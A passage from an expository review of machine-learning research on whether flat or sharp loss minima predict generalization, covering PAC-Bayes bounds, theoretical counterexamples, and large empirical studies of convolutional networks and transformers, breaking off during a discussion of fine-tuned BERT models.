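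They also measured noise tolerance directly by adding random noise to networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With σ = 0.01, the average loss rose by 0.86 in a ResNet-18 and by 0.39 in a ResNet-50. At that noise level, the penalty for sharpness would be far larger in these networks than the illustrative distance penalty of 0.11. For the ResNet-50, the curvature formula's prediction was close at σ = 0.02 (4.97 against a measured 5.03) but three times too high at σ = 0.01.

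The bound also suggests a training method: limiting how far each layer can move from its pre-trained weights. Ju and colleagues combined this with a loss that corrects for wrong labels. On a set of 750 clip-art images with 41% of the labels wrong, early stopping gave 73.9% test accuracy, the corrected loss alone 78.0%, the distance limits alone 82.8%, and both together 83.3%. Most of the gain came from the distance limits, which supports the distance part of the bound, but the experiment did not vary curvature separately.

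Ju and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for training from scratch, with distance measured from the random initial weights.

### Why a bound doesn't rank models

A bound is an upper limit on the generalization gap, and a model's actual gap can be far below it. Suppose that model A has a bound of 0.2 and a gap of 0.15, while the sharper model B has a bound of 0.9 and a gap of 0.05. Both satisfy the theorem, yet the sharper model generalizes better. Across many such models, sharpness and the gap could be negatively correlated without contradicting any proof.

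PAC-Bayes bounds are compatible with the rescaling objection, which shows that sharp networks can generalize well. If rescaling makes a network very sharp, its bound may become useless, but its test error stays the same.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a precedent from older theory, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. In practice, models with a higher VC dimension usually generalize better, even though their generalization bounds are worse.

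The bounds also depend on how far the weights are from their starting point, so a flatter model may have a higher bound if it has moved farther. This can easily happen when models are trained with different learning rates, because a higher rate tends to move the weights farther and lead to flatter minima.

### Flattest networks that fail

A theorem about sharpness alone would have to show that the flattest networks that fit the training data generalize. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), Wen, Li and Ma tested this claim on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each input was a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct label was the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

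They proved results for four designs and trained each with SAM on 100 examples with d = 30:

| Design | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM find a solution that generalizes? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Without biases (constants added to the hidden units' inputs), the flattest solutions generalize once the number of training examples is somewhat larger than d. The proof for batch normalization needs a stronger condition on the training set, though SAM succeeded without that condition.

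Adding biases changes the answer because it allows a network to memorize. A rectified unit without a bias responds to about half of all possible inputs, but with a suitable bias it can respond to only one training example. A network can therefore assign one hidden unit to each training example and output zero for every other input. With 100 training examples and d = 30, such a network classifies 100 of about a billion possible inputs correctly.

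Wen and colleagues proved that this network is as flat as any network that fits the data. They also constructed an equally flat network that classifies every input correctly, using four hidden units that each detect one of the possible combinations of the first two numbers. In both networks, exactly one hidden unit responds to each training example, and the trace has its smallest possible value, 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3. The trace depends only on how the network responds to its training examples, so it doesn't measure whether a unit detects a useful pattern or just a single example.

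In the experiments on networks with biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution generalized much worse. SAM's test performance started getting worse after 4,000 epochs.

The result is more puzzling for the design with layer normalization, which divides the hidden units' outputs by their overall length. A memorizing network is again among the flattest solutions, but SAM found a network that generalized almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM must be doing something besides minimizing sharpness. This fits evidence from larger image classifiers that batch noise and changes in features contribute to SAM's success, although the experiments on these toy networks don't show the cause.

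These results rule out a general theorem that low sharpness guarantees generalization, at least when sharpness is measured by the trace. Like the counterexample from Fan and colleagues, they leave open the possibility that flatness helps among the solutions that ordinary training finds.

### The flattest copy of each network

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) prove a more favourable theorem in *Flatness and Generalization*. They study multi-index models, in which the correct output depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input space. For example, the output might depend on one weighted sum of 100 measurements. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the network again has one hidden layer, without biases.

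They first dealt with rescaling, which can make a network as sharp as one likes but not as flat as one likes. In the two-weight example, the trace never falls below 2, its value at (1, 1). For a network of rectified units with d inputs, the lowest trace that rescaling can reach is roughly

√d × Σⱼ |aⱼ|

where aⱼ is the output weight of hidden unit j after its input weights have been scaled to length 1. One can then compare networks by their flattest copies.

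Vardhan and colleagues proved that one class of bad solutions can't be among the flattest. These are networks that fit the training data even though their hidden units are nearly unrelated to the directions that determine the output. With rectified units and n training examples, even their flattest copies are sharper than the theoretical minimum by a factor of about √n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 examples, that is about 100.

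They also proved that the flattest solutions generalize, but under stronger assumptions. A network of the given type must be able to represent the true relationship almost exactly. The training labels must also contain very little noise, and few real datasets are clean enough. With 10,000 examples, 20,000 hidden units and a signal of order 1, the noise can have a standard deviation of only about 0.00007, again ignoring constants.

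This theorem seems to conflict with the memorizing networks of Wen and colleagues. Vardhan and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, but their explanation looks wrong. The memorizing construction requires every training input to be a corner of the shape that the inputs enclose, and they state that normally distributed inputs are unlikely to meet this condition. In high dimensions, random inputs almost always meet it, just as three random points in three-dimensional space form the corners of a triangle.

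A better explanation may be a limitation they acknowledge. Their theorems hold with high probability for a single network and have not been extended to all the flattest networks at once. A memorizing network's hidden units depend on the training examples, so a result about a network chosen without regard to those examples may not apply to it.

Their experiments have the same restriction. They drew hidden weights at random, controlled how closely these weights aligned with the true directions, and then computed the output weights that gave the flattest fit. When the output was a sum of five simple functions, flatter solutions had lower test loss for every type of hidden unit they tried. For a single function and rectified units, flatness was poorly connected to test loss, because some badly aligned networks were flat but had high test loss. The connection also failed for a relationship that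 a network with one hidden layer can't represent well. These exceptions are consistent with the theory because each violates one of its assumptions, but they also show that the result depends heavily on matching the network to the data.

### A model with a known answer

The right kind of flatness can also depend on the data, as in the simple linear model that Andriushchenko and colleagues used to compare average-case and worst-case sharpness. In this model, called a diagonal linear network, the prediction is

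β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, with each βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ

The weights are the u's and v's. The solutions β = (2, 0, 0, 0) and β = (1, 1, 1, 1) both predict 2 for the input (1, 1, 0, 0), so they fit that training example equally well. For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 2.

If each uᵢ can move in proportion to √|uᵢ/vᵢ| and each vᵢ in proportion to √|vᵢ/uᵢ|, then, up to a common factor, average-case sharpness is again the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. The last two columns use the more common scaling, in which each weight moves in proportion to its own size, so the coefficients' squares replace their absolute values.

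| Solution | Average-case | Worst-case | Average-case, common scaling | Worst-case, common scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Average-case sharpness favours the first solution, which suits a sparse truth (only a few inputs matter). Worst-case sharpness favours the second, which suits a truth in which every input matters about equally. The choice of scaling matters too. Both scalings remove the original rescaling problem, but under the common one, the average-case measure doesn't distinguish the solutions.

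The formulas assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled across the training set. If this were exactly true, only one β would fit the data, but the interesting case is when many do. The average-case formula still holds without the full assumption, because the trace requires only that the inputs be equally scaled, but the worst-case formula may not.

Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 diagonal networks with 200 coefficients each on a problem in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero, varying the learning rate and the random initial weights. The rescaled trace closely matched the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and it correlated better with test loss than the plain trace did. Kendall's tau between the rescaled trace and test loss was around 0.8, so the two ranked about 90% of pairs of networks the same way. But the rescaled trace and the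 largest eigenvalue of the same rescaled Hessian could rank the networks in roughly opposite orders.

A tau of 0.8 strongly supports the flat-minima hypothesis in this setting, but the researchers knew that the truth was sparse and could choose the sharpness measure to suit it. Nobody can yet do this for large networks trained on real images or text.

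## Does sharpness predict generalization among models trained from scratch?

No theorem covers every network, so researchers have tested the hypothesis by training many networks and checking whether the sharper ones generalize worse. For networks trained from scratch, the result depends mostly on which ones they compare. Sharper networks often do generalize worse among convolutional networks whose training differs only in a setting such as the learning rate. When researchers compare transformers, or mix networks trained with and without data augmentation, the correlation is usually weak and often reversed, with sharper networks generalizing better.

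### Thousands of small networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large study of this kind, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings, with three values for each: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimizer, depth, width and dropout (the share of units randomly switched off at each training step). They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which made 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks. They then tested how well each of over 40 measures ranked the networks by generalization gap.

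They stopped training each network when its training loss reached about 0.01. Some networks learn faster than others, so stopping them all after the same number of epochs would have left them with different training losses, which alone could have predicted much of the generalization gap. They also left out data augmentation. Networks trained with it often couldn't reach a loss of 0.01, and they consistently generalized better, so a measure could have scored well just by reflecting which networks had used it.

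The most successful measure was a worst-case sharpness that scales each perturbation to the size of the weight. Sharpness here is the inverse of the largest relative change in the weights that keeps training error at or below 10%. If one network tolerates changes of 2% and another only 0.5%, the second is four times as sharp. Most other definitions instead measure the damage done by a perturbation of fixed size.

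Kendall's tau between this measure and the generalization gap was 0.484 on CIFAR-10 and 0.568 on SVHN. A tau of 0.484 means that the sharper network had the larger gap in about 74% of pairs.

Jiang and colleagues worried that a measure could get a high tau for a trivial reason. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in their experiments, so a measure that detected depth and was otherwise random would have an overall tau of 0.362. To guard against this, they compared networks that differed in only one setting. For batch size, for example, they computed tau for three networks with batches of 32, 64 and 128 and the other six settings identical. They averaged tau over the 729 such trios for each setting, then averaged the results for the seven settings. The measure that detects only depth scores 0.11 by this method.

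The table gives results for three kinds of worst-case sharpness on CIFAR-10. The last column is the measure Jiang and colleagues list as "sharpness", which combines unscaled sharpness with the distance between the initial and trained weights.

| Setting that varies | Scaled to the weights | Unscaled | Unscaled, combined with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.532 | 0.537 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.711 | 0.449 |
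| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.592 | 0.233 |
| Optimizer | 0.297 | 0.296 | 0.221 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.776 | 0.826 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.263 | −0.004 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | −0.326 | −0.523 |
| Average | 0.516 | 0.406 | 0.248 |

Sharpness most clearly fails to predict generalization when dropout varies. More dropout almost always reduced the generalization gap, but it tended to make networks sharper by both unscaled measures. Scaling perturbations to the weights removed this inverse relationship but left only a weak correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap.

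Including distance made the predictions worse because networks with more dropout or higher learning rates moved farther from their initial weights but generalized better. Averaged over the seven settings, tau between distance and the gap was −0.341. This is a problem for predicting generalization with PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalize distance. When Jiang and colleagues put their best measure into a full PAC-Bayes bound, with distance measured from the initial weights, its average score fell from 0.516 to −0.541.

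For comparison, they also ranked the networks by their true generalization gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This ranking averaged a score of 0.487, slightly below that of scaled sharpness, but its overall tau was 0.714, far above the 0.484 for scaled sharpness. Scaled sharpness therefore predicted the effect of changing one setting well, but was worse at comparing networks that differed in several.

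The result doesn't depend on comparing networks of different depth or width, which is open to the objection that these networks have different weights and so aren't minima of the same loss. The average for scaled sharpness over the other five settings is 0.504.

Correlation could also arise because a setting affects both sharpness and the gap, without one causing the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated how much knowing which of two networks is sharper reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. For scaled sharpness, the reduction was about 17%, but it can be as low as 5% when the values of two settings are already known for both networks. Much of the predictive power therefore overlaps with information about the settings. The remaining 5% could reflect a causal effect or the influence of settings the calculation didn't control for.

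### What an average can hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) criticized this method because averages can hide failures. It argued that researchers should ask how robustly a measure works across conditions. If flatness explains generalization, it should do so under every set of conditions, not just most.

In the table above, for example, the measure in the last column averages 0.248, which looks like a modest success, but its predictions about dropout are mostly backwards. Each entry is also an average over 729 trios. The 0.148 for scaled sharpness and dropout could mean that the measure ranked 57% of the trios perfectly and the other 43% in exactly the reverse order, or that it was slightly better than chance everywhere. These possibilities have different implications for the flat-minima hypothesis but produce the same average.

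The positive results still stand despite the criticism. Scaled sharpness had a positive average for every setting on both datasets, and few of the other measures did. But this is evidence of a tendency within one family of networks, and that tendency may have many exceptions.

### Changing the largest eigenvalue

A more direct way to look for exceptions is to change sharpness deliberately. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton did this for the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λₘₐₓ, in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy, mostly without batch normalization, and kept the learning rate constant during each run.

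Raising the learning rate lowered λₘₐₓ whether the batch size was 100 or 5,000. This is expected, because full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η quickly leaves any region where λₘₐₓ is well above 2/η, and typically spends most of training where λₘₐₓ is near 2/η. With batches of 100, higher learning rates also improved test accuracy, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. With batches of 5,000, accuracy stopped improving while λₘₐₓ kept falling. Some small-batch networks were also much more accurate than large-batch networks with about the same λₘₐₓ.

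Kaur and colleagues then raised the batch size and the learning rate together, keeping their ratio constant. They paired batch sizes of 100, 200 and 500 with learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025. Test accuracy stayed about the same, but λₘₐₓ was lower at higher learning rates. The corresponding values of 2/η are 400, 200 and 80, so the curvature could change considerably.

SAM gave a similar result. A larger SAM radius lowered λₘₐₓ at both batch sizes, but it improved accuracy only with small batches and could slightly reduce it with large ones. In networks with batch normalization, however, SAM helped at both batch sizes, although that comparison used only one run per setting.

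Dropout and batch normalization provided two more exceptions:

- On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, dropout rates up to 0.2 improved accuracy and higher rates kept lowering λₘₐₓ. At a rate of 0.7, a network could be flatter than at 0.1 and less accurate.
- Batch normalization changed accuracy while leaving λₘₐₓ about the same at most learning rates. It helped at high learning rates and hurt at low ones.

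The dropout result also differs from that of Jiang and colleagues, who found that networks tended to become sharper with more dropout when sharpness was measured with unscaled perturbations. The two studies used different networks, data and measures, so even the effect of dropout on sharpness isn't settled.

These experiments are good evidence that lowering λₘₐₓ is not enough to improve generalization, and that methods can improve generalization without lowering λₘₐₓ. They are weaker evidence that flatness in general doesn't help, because λₘₐₓ depends on the scale of the weights, and Kaur and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to other measures such as the trace. Dropout and larger batches also affect a network in ways besides changing its sharpness, so flatness could help generalization while another effect of very high dropout harms it more.

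### Mixing training recipes

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness measures that correct for scale predict generalization better. Their test was easier than Jiang and colleagues' in one respect, because they did not compare different architectures. But they also varied data augmentation, which Jiang and colleagues did not.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s, which are convolutional networks, and 200 small image transformers on CIFAR-10. They drew the learning rate at random from a hundredfold range and used either ordinary SGD or SAM with one of two radii. About half the networks trained on heavily altered images, and about half used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These two choices divide the networks into four groups. After 200 epochs, they kept only the networks with at most 1% training error, which left more ResNets than transformers.

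They also studied 56 larger transformers that another team had trained from scratch on ImageNet. That team did 28 training runs of 300 epochs, one for each combination of seven levels of augmentation, two levels of weight decay, and either using or not using both dropout and a related method that skips whole layers. It then tuned two copies of each network for a final 20,000 steps, one at each of two learning rates. Since this tuning used the same ImageNet data, it is reasonable to count the networks as trained from scratch. But the 56 networks are 28 closely related pairs, so they provide less evidence than 56 independent ones would. Their test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.

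The table gives Kendall's tau between adaptive sharpness and test error, with all networks of each kind pooled. In each case, ρ limits the relative change in each weight separately.

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | With logit normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Worst-case, ρ = 0.001 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Average-case, ρ = 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.36 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Worst-case, ρ = 0.0005 | −0.20 | −0.68 |
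| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Average-case, ρ = 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.45 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | Worst-case, ρ = 0.002 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | Average-case, ρ = 0.05 | 0.46 | −0.55 |

Logit normalization, which prevents confidence from counting as flatness, raises tau in every row and changes its sign in four. For the same ImageNet networks, it can turn a moderate negative correlation into a moderate positive one.

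For ResNets, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within each of the four groups. Worst-case adaptive sharpness with logit normalization and a small radius had the strongest correlation. But sharpness did not rank networks correctly across groups, and the correlation was much weaker when the groups were pooled.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 48 versions of sharpness (12 definitions at four radii each). For the ResNets, 27 of the pooled correlations were positive and 21 were negative, ranging from −0.53 to 0.30. All 16 versions of ordinary sharpness, which doesn't correct for the scale of the weights, had positive correlations, between 0.14 and 0.30. Of the 16 versions of adaptive sharpness without logit normalization, 14 had negative correlations. So the correction that improved the correlation for Kwon and colleagues made it worse in the pooled comparison, although the adaptive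 measures did better on average within groups.

Changing the radius could also change the sign of tau. For the ResNets, tau for worst-case adaptive sharpness without logit normalization was −0.36 at a radius of 0.001 and 0.26 at a radius of 0.008. Using smaller groups of examples made little difference.

The results for transformers trained on CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. All 48 versions of sharpness correlated negatively with test error, from −0.04 to −0.68, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error. Sharpness did not consistently predict test error within groups either. The one partial exception was the group trained with augmentation, where several definitions of sharpness did predict it. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that fitting the training data more closely still helped these networks, while most of the others had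 already converged and gained nothing from a higher learning rate.

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that their ImageNet results support neither a strong correlation nor the weaker claim that the flattest models generalize well. This is fair for worst-case sharpness, their main measure, but too strong for average-case sharpness with logit normalization. Tau for that measure was between 0.42 and 0.46 at all three radii they tried, and they acknowledge in their appendix that low values did indicate low test error. The measure could have done well by luck, since it was one of several. It also did poorly on another set of transformers, trained on CIFAR-10, with values from −0.11 to −0.40, so it isn't yet a reliable predictor.

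The choice between test error and generalization gap made little difference. The CIFAR-10 networks had almost no training error, so the two measures were nearly the same. The ImageNet networks had some training error, but using the gap instead of test error changed the correlations only slightly. Because the ImageNet networks were not at a minimum, their gradients may have distorted worst-case sharpness. This could partly explain why average-case sharpness did better on ImageNet.

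The CIFAR-10 results also gave little support to the claim that the flattest models generalize best. The flattest ResNets generalized best under two of the definitions, at particular radii, but other ResNets that were nearly as flat generalized much worse. The flattest transformers did not generalize best under any definition or radius tested.

Flatness predicted out-of-distribution accuracy no better than in-distribution accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the highest ResNet correlation in the table fell from 0.30 to 0.18, and the lowest transformer correlation went from −0.68 to −0.63. On ImageNet, correlations for sketches, artistic renderings and unusual photographs mostly had the same sign as those for the ordinary test set. For average-case sharpness at the smallest radius, tau on these datasets was between 0.31 and 0.42 with logit normalization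 and between −0.60 and −0.40 without it.

These results contradict those of Jiang and colleagues less than they seem to. Their experiments used only convolutional networks and no augmentation, so they resemble one of the four ResNet groups, within which sharpness predicted generalization well. Čović and colleagues likewise found positive correlations among networks that shared an optimizer and a constant learning rate, but mostly not across optimizers. The correlation seems to be real within some families of similar networks, but it doesn't extend to all the networks a practitioner might choose between. The transformer results suggest that for newer architectures it may not hold even within families.

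### Recent studies that disagree

Three studies from 2025 reached very different conclusions. They measured different things in different comparisons, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

| Study | Measure | Comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Mainly relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm | Networks trained with and without augmentation, weight decay or SAM | Better networks are often sharper |
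| *Rényi Sharpness* | Unevenness of the Hessian eigenvalues | Networks with different learning rates, optimizers and weight decay | Sharper networks have larger gaps |
| Han and colleagues | Relative flatness | One network at different times, with or without a penalty on flatness | Flatness may be necessary |

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained each network from ten random seeds, using the same initial weights and order of examples for every training method. They tested ResNets, transformers and an older type of convolutional network, and repeated some experiments with other batch sizes and learning rates.

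The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is test accuracy plus the reported gap, and a higher value of either sharpness measure means a sharper network.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
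| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

Across the six averages, tau between sharpness and test error is −1 for both measures, which is exactly the reverse of the ranking the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. On CIFAR-100, tau for relative flatness is −0.6, because the networks with weight decay were sharper than the baseline but not reliably more accurate.

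Still, this is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. All the networks trained for the same number of epochs rather than to the same training loss, a problem Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid. The Fisher–Rao norm reflects how much the training loss changes when all the weights grow or shrink together. If a network fits every training example with near certainty, small changes to its weights barely affect the loss, so it looks flat. The augmented networks had not fitted the training images as completely. Mason-Williams and colleagues didn't normalize the logits, so part of the large difference in sharpness may come from a difference in confidence.

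A third measure they used, the average absolute change in loss over 100 tiny perturbations, has a related weakness. Taking absolute values stops the effects of the gradient from cancelling, so at such a small radius the measure may mostly reflect the slope of the loss rather than its curvature.

Differences in training accuracy can't explain the effect of SAM, though. The baseline and SAM networks both reached about 100% training accuracy, but the SAM networks had about twice the relative flatness value and were 7.4 percentage points more accurate. Their training losses could still have differed. Foret and colleagues, by contrast, found that SAM greatly reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue in a different network. SAM may lower the curvature in the steepest direction while raising other measures, such as relative flatness.

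The pattern was less consistent on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43. Augmentation raised test accuracy only to 50.8% but increased the norm to 25.9. The augmented networks reached only about 71% training accuracy, against nearly 100% for the baseline, so the comparison provides little evidence about the shape of the loss around good minima.

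Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that, among networks trained without any of these methods, flatter ones tended to have smaller generalization gaps, which fits the results for similar networks in the earlier studies. This tendency did not appear among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports the most favourable results for a link between curvature and generalization. It compared ResNets and a small image transformer on CIFAR-10, and ResNets on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Rényi sharpness had a strong positive correlation with the generalization gap, stronger than those of the trace, the Fisher–Rao norm and the sharpness measures used in SAM and its adaptive version.

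One reason for caution is that the measure has an adjustable parameter, its order α, which controls how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. For each comparison, the researchers plotted the value of α that gave the highest correlation. Choosing the best of several versions after seeing the results raises the correlation even if the measure is useless. They gave the measures from SAM and its adaptive version a similar advantage by searching over 13 radii, so the comparison with those two was not entirely one-sided.

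They also proposed a rule for choosing α from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution. Under this rule, α should be below 1 if the important eigenvalues form well-separated clusters, and above 1 otherwise. The best value agreed with the rule in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, or 89%. The rule makes the choice of α less arbitrary, but a stricter test would use it to set α in advance and then report the correlations on new networks.

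The researchers also defined the generalization gap as test loss minus training loss, while Jiang and colleagues used error rates. A network that is more confident in its mistakes has a higher test loss, even if it makes the same number of them. A measure that predicts this gap well might therefore be partly predicting overconfidence.

More importantly, the study varied the learning rate, optimizer and weight decay but not data augmentation, so its networks were more alike than those in Andriushchenko and colleagues or Mason-Williams and colleagues. Ordinary sharpness measures had already done well in some comparisons among similar networks. The transformer result is the most interesting because other measures failed on transformers. It is still unclear whether Rényi sharpness would also rank networks correctly if only some were trained with augmentation.

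Han and colleagues followed individual networks through grokking rather than comparing finished networks. Their claim that flatness may be necessary for generalization seems to conflict with the finding by Mason-Williams and colleagues, using the same measure, that the most accurate networks were the sharpest. But a network could become flatter as it starts to generalize while its final sharpness still depends on how it was trained. For example, sharpness might fall from 50,000 to 5,000 in a network trained with augmentation and from 1,000 to 35 in one trained without it (the starting values are invented), and the augmented network could still generalize better.

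Testing whether flatness is necessary also requires a threshold for how flat a network has to be. Han and colleagues' experiments don't give one that applies across training methods, and the 140-fold range in the ResNet-18 results suggests that any such threshold would have to be very loose. Opazo's finding that their penalty can change a network for reasons unrelated to flatness further weakens the case that flatness is necessary.

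## Does sharpness predict generalization among fine-tuned models?

The evidence so far suggests that sharpness doesn't reliably predict generalization among fine-tuned models. Most of it comes from three groups of transformers that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied. Sharpness had at most a weak positive correlation with in-distribution test error in each group. Most of the clear correlations were negative, especially on out-of-distribution tests. But the models varied in different ways from group to group, which limits what we can conclude from each correlation.

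### Three groups of models

Other teams had already fine-tuned the models.

| Group | Models | Fine-tuning task | What differs between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72 | Classifying ImageNet photographs | Learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay, label smoothing and augmentation in fine-tuning |
| ImageNet-21k | 54 | Classifying ImageNet photographs | Augmentation, weight decay and dropout in pre-training, and the learning rate in fine-tuning |
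| BERT | 50 | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed in fine-tuning |

Andriushchenko and colleagues used only adaptive sharpness, in 12 versions: worst-case or average-case, with or without logit normalization, at three radii each. They measured it on 2,048 examples from the fine-tuning data, so a model's sharpness describes the fine-tuning loss, not the pre-training loss, and doesn't change with the test set it is compared with.

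Chance can produce small correlations in groups of this size. If sharpness were unrelated to error, Kendall's tau would fall outside ±0.16 about 5% of the time for 72 independent models, and outside ±0.19 equally often for 50. With 12 versions and several test sets, a few values slightly beyond these limits are weak evidence of a relationship.

### CLIP models with different fine-tuning settings

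OpenAI's CLIP model learned to match images with their captions. It can classify photographs without fine-tuning by checking which class name fits best, but fine-tuning on ImageNet makes it more accurate on that dataset. The 71 fine-tuned models all started from the same CLIP weights, with settings drawn at random. The 72nd model, the base model, appears in only 71 of the 2,556 pairs, so it can't change tau by more than about 0.06.

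The table gives tau between sharpness and test error. ImageNet is the in-distribution test set. The other test sets are ImageNet-R (artistic renderings), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions).

| Sharpness | Logit normalization | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
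| Worst-case, ρ = 0.002 | No | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| Worst-case, ρ = 0.002 | Yes | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Average-case, smallest radius | No | 0.13 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Average-case, smallest radius | Yes | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| Average-case, largest radius | No | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Average-case, largest radius | Yes | −0.19 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

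Sharpness barely predicts error on ImageNet itself. Across all 12 versions, tau ranges from −0.21 to 0.20, with seven values positive and five negative. Even at the highest tau, the sharper model had the higher error in only 60% of pairs. Results were similar on ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected in the same way as the first.

On the shifted test sets, 44 of the 48 correlations between sharpness and test error are negative, so the sharper model usually did better. The correlation of −0.58 on ImageNet-A means that the sharper model had the lower error in 79% of pairs. Replacing test error with the generalization gap changed the CLIP correlations only slightly.

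Sharpness is the same in every column, so the change of sign from 0.20 to −0.58 must come from the test errors. The models that did best on ImageNet were often not the ones that did best on ImageNet-A, so a single sharpness value can't predict both rankings, whatever its definition.

This is strong evidence against the idea that flat solutions withstand distribution shift better, at least for this kind of model. It doesn't show that sharpness itself helps, because five settings varied at once and any of them could affect both sharpness and test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect the learning rate, since lower rates gave sharper models and changed CLIP's original features less. Another possible explanation is label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident and so changes measured sharpness unless one normalizes the logits. But normalization leaves most of the negative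 correlations in place, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

### ImageNet-21k models with different pre-training

The second group shows a negative correlation on the in-distribution test as well. These image transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes and is much larger than the usual ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The team took one model from each of 28 pre-training recipes and fine-tuned it at two learning rates, 0.01 and 0.03. Two of the 56 fine-tuned models failed almost completely, which left 54.

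Worst-case sharpness with logit normalization at ρ = 0.002 had a correlation with error (tau) of −0.48 on ImageNet and between −0.33 and −0.51 on the four shifted test sets. The other measures had much weaker correlations, but all 12 measures had negative correlations on ImageNet.

At most 27 of the 1,431 pairs of models in this group share the same pre-trained weights, so tau almost entirely compares models that started fine-tuning from different weights. Sharpness after fine-tuning may therefore reflect how a model was pre-trained more than how fine-tuning changed it. The pairs that share pre-trained weights also make the group less informative than 54 independent models would be.

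Its main advantage is its close counterpart, the 56 ImageNet transformers trained from scratch. The two sets share the same architecture, recipes and final tuning on ImageNet, and differ only in the dataset used in the earlier stage. The table compares tau on the ImageNet test set.

| Sharpness | Logit normalization | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, ρ = 0.002 | Yes | 0.08 | −0.48 |
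| Worst-case, ρ = 0.002 | No | −0.42 | −0.10 |
| Average-case, ρ = 0.05 | Yes | 0.46 | −0.11 |
| Average-case, ρ = 0.05 | No | −0.55 | −0.02 |

Pre-training on other data does not consistently make the correlation more negative. From the third column to the fourth, tau falls in two rows and rises in the other two. For worst-case sharpness, logit normalization raises tau in the models trained only on ImageNet and lowers it in the others. Normalized average-case sharpness, the only measure that looked promising in models trained from scratch, no longer predicts generalization after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

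Andriushchenko and colleagues also plotted the two groups together. The models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k generalized better but had much higher worst-case sharpness. Their normalized average-case sharpness was about the same or higher. More pre-training data evidently improved these models without making the fine-tuning loss flatter.

### BERT models with different random seeds

The BERT group is the cleanest of the three because its models differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. A correlation in this group therefore can't come from differences in learning rate, weight decay or augmentation.

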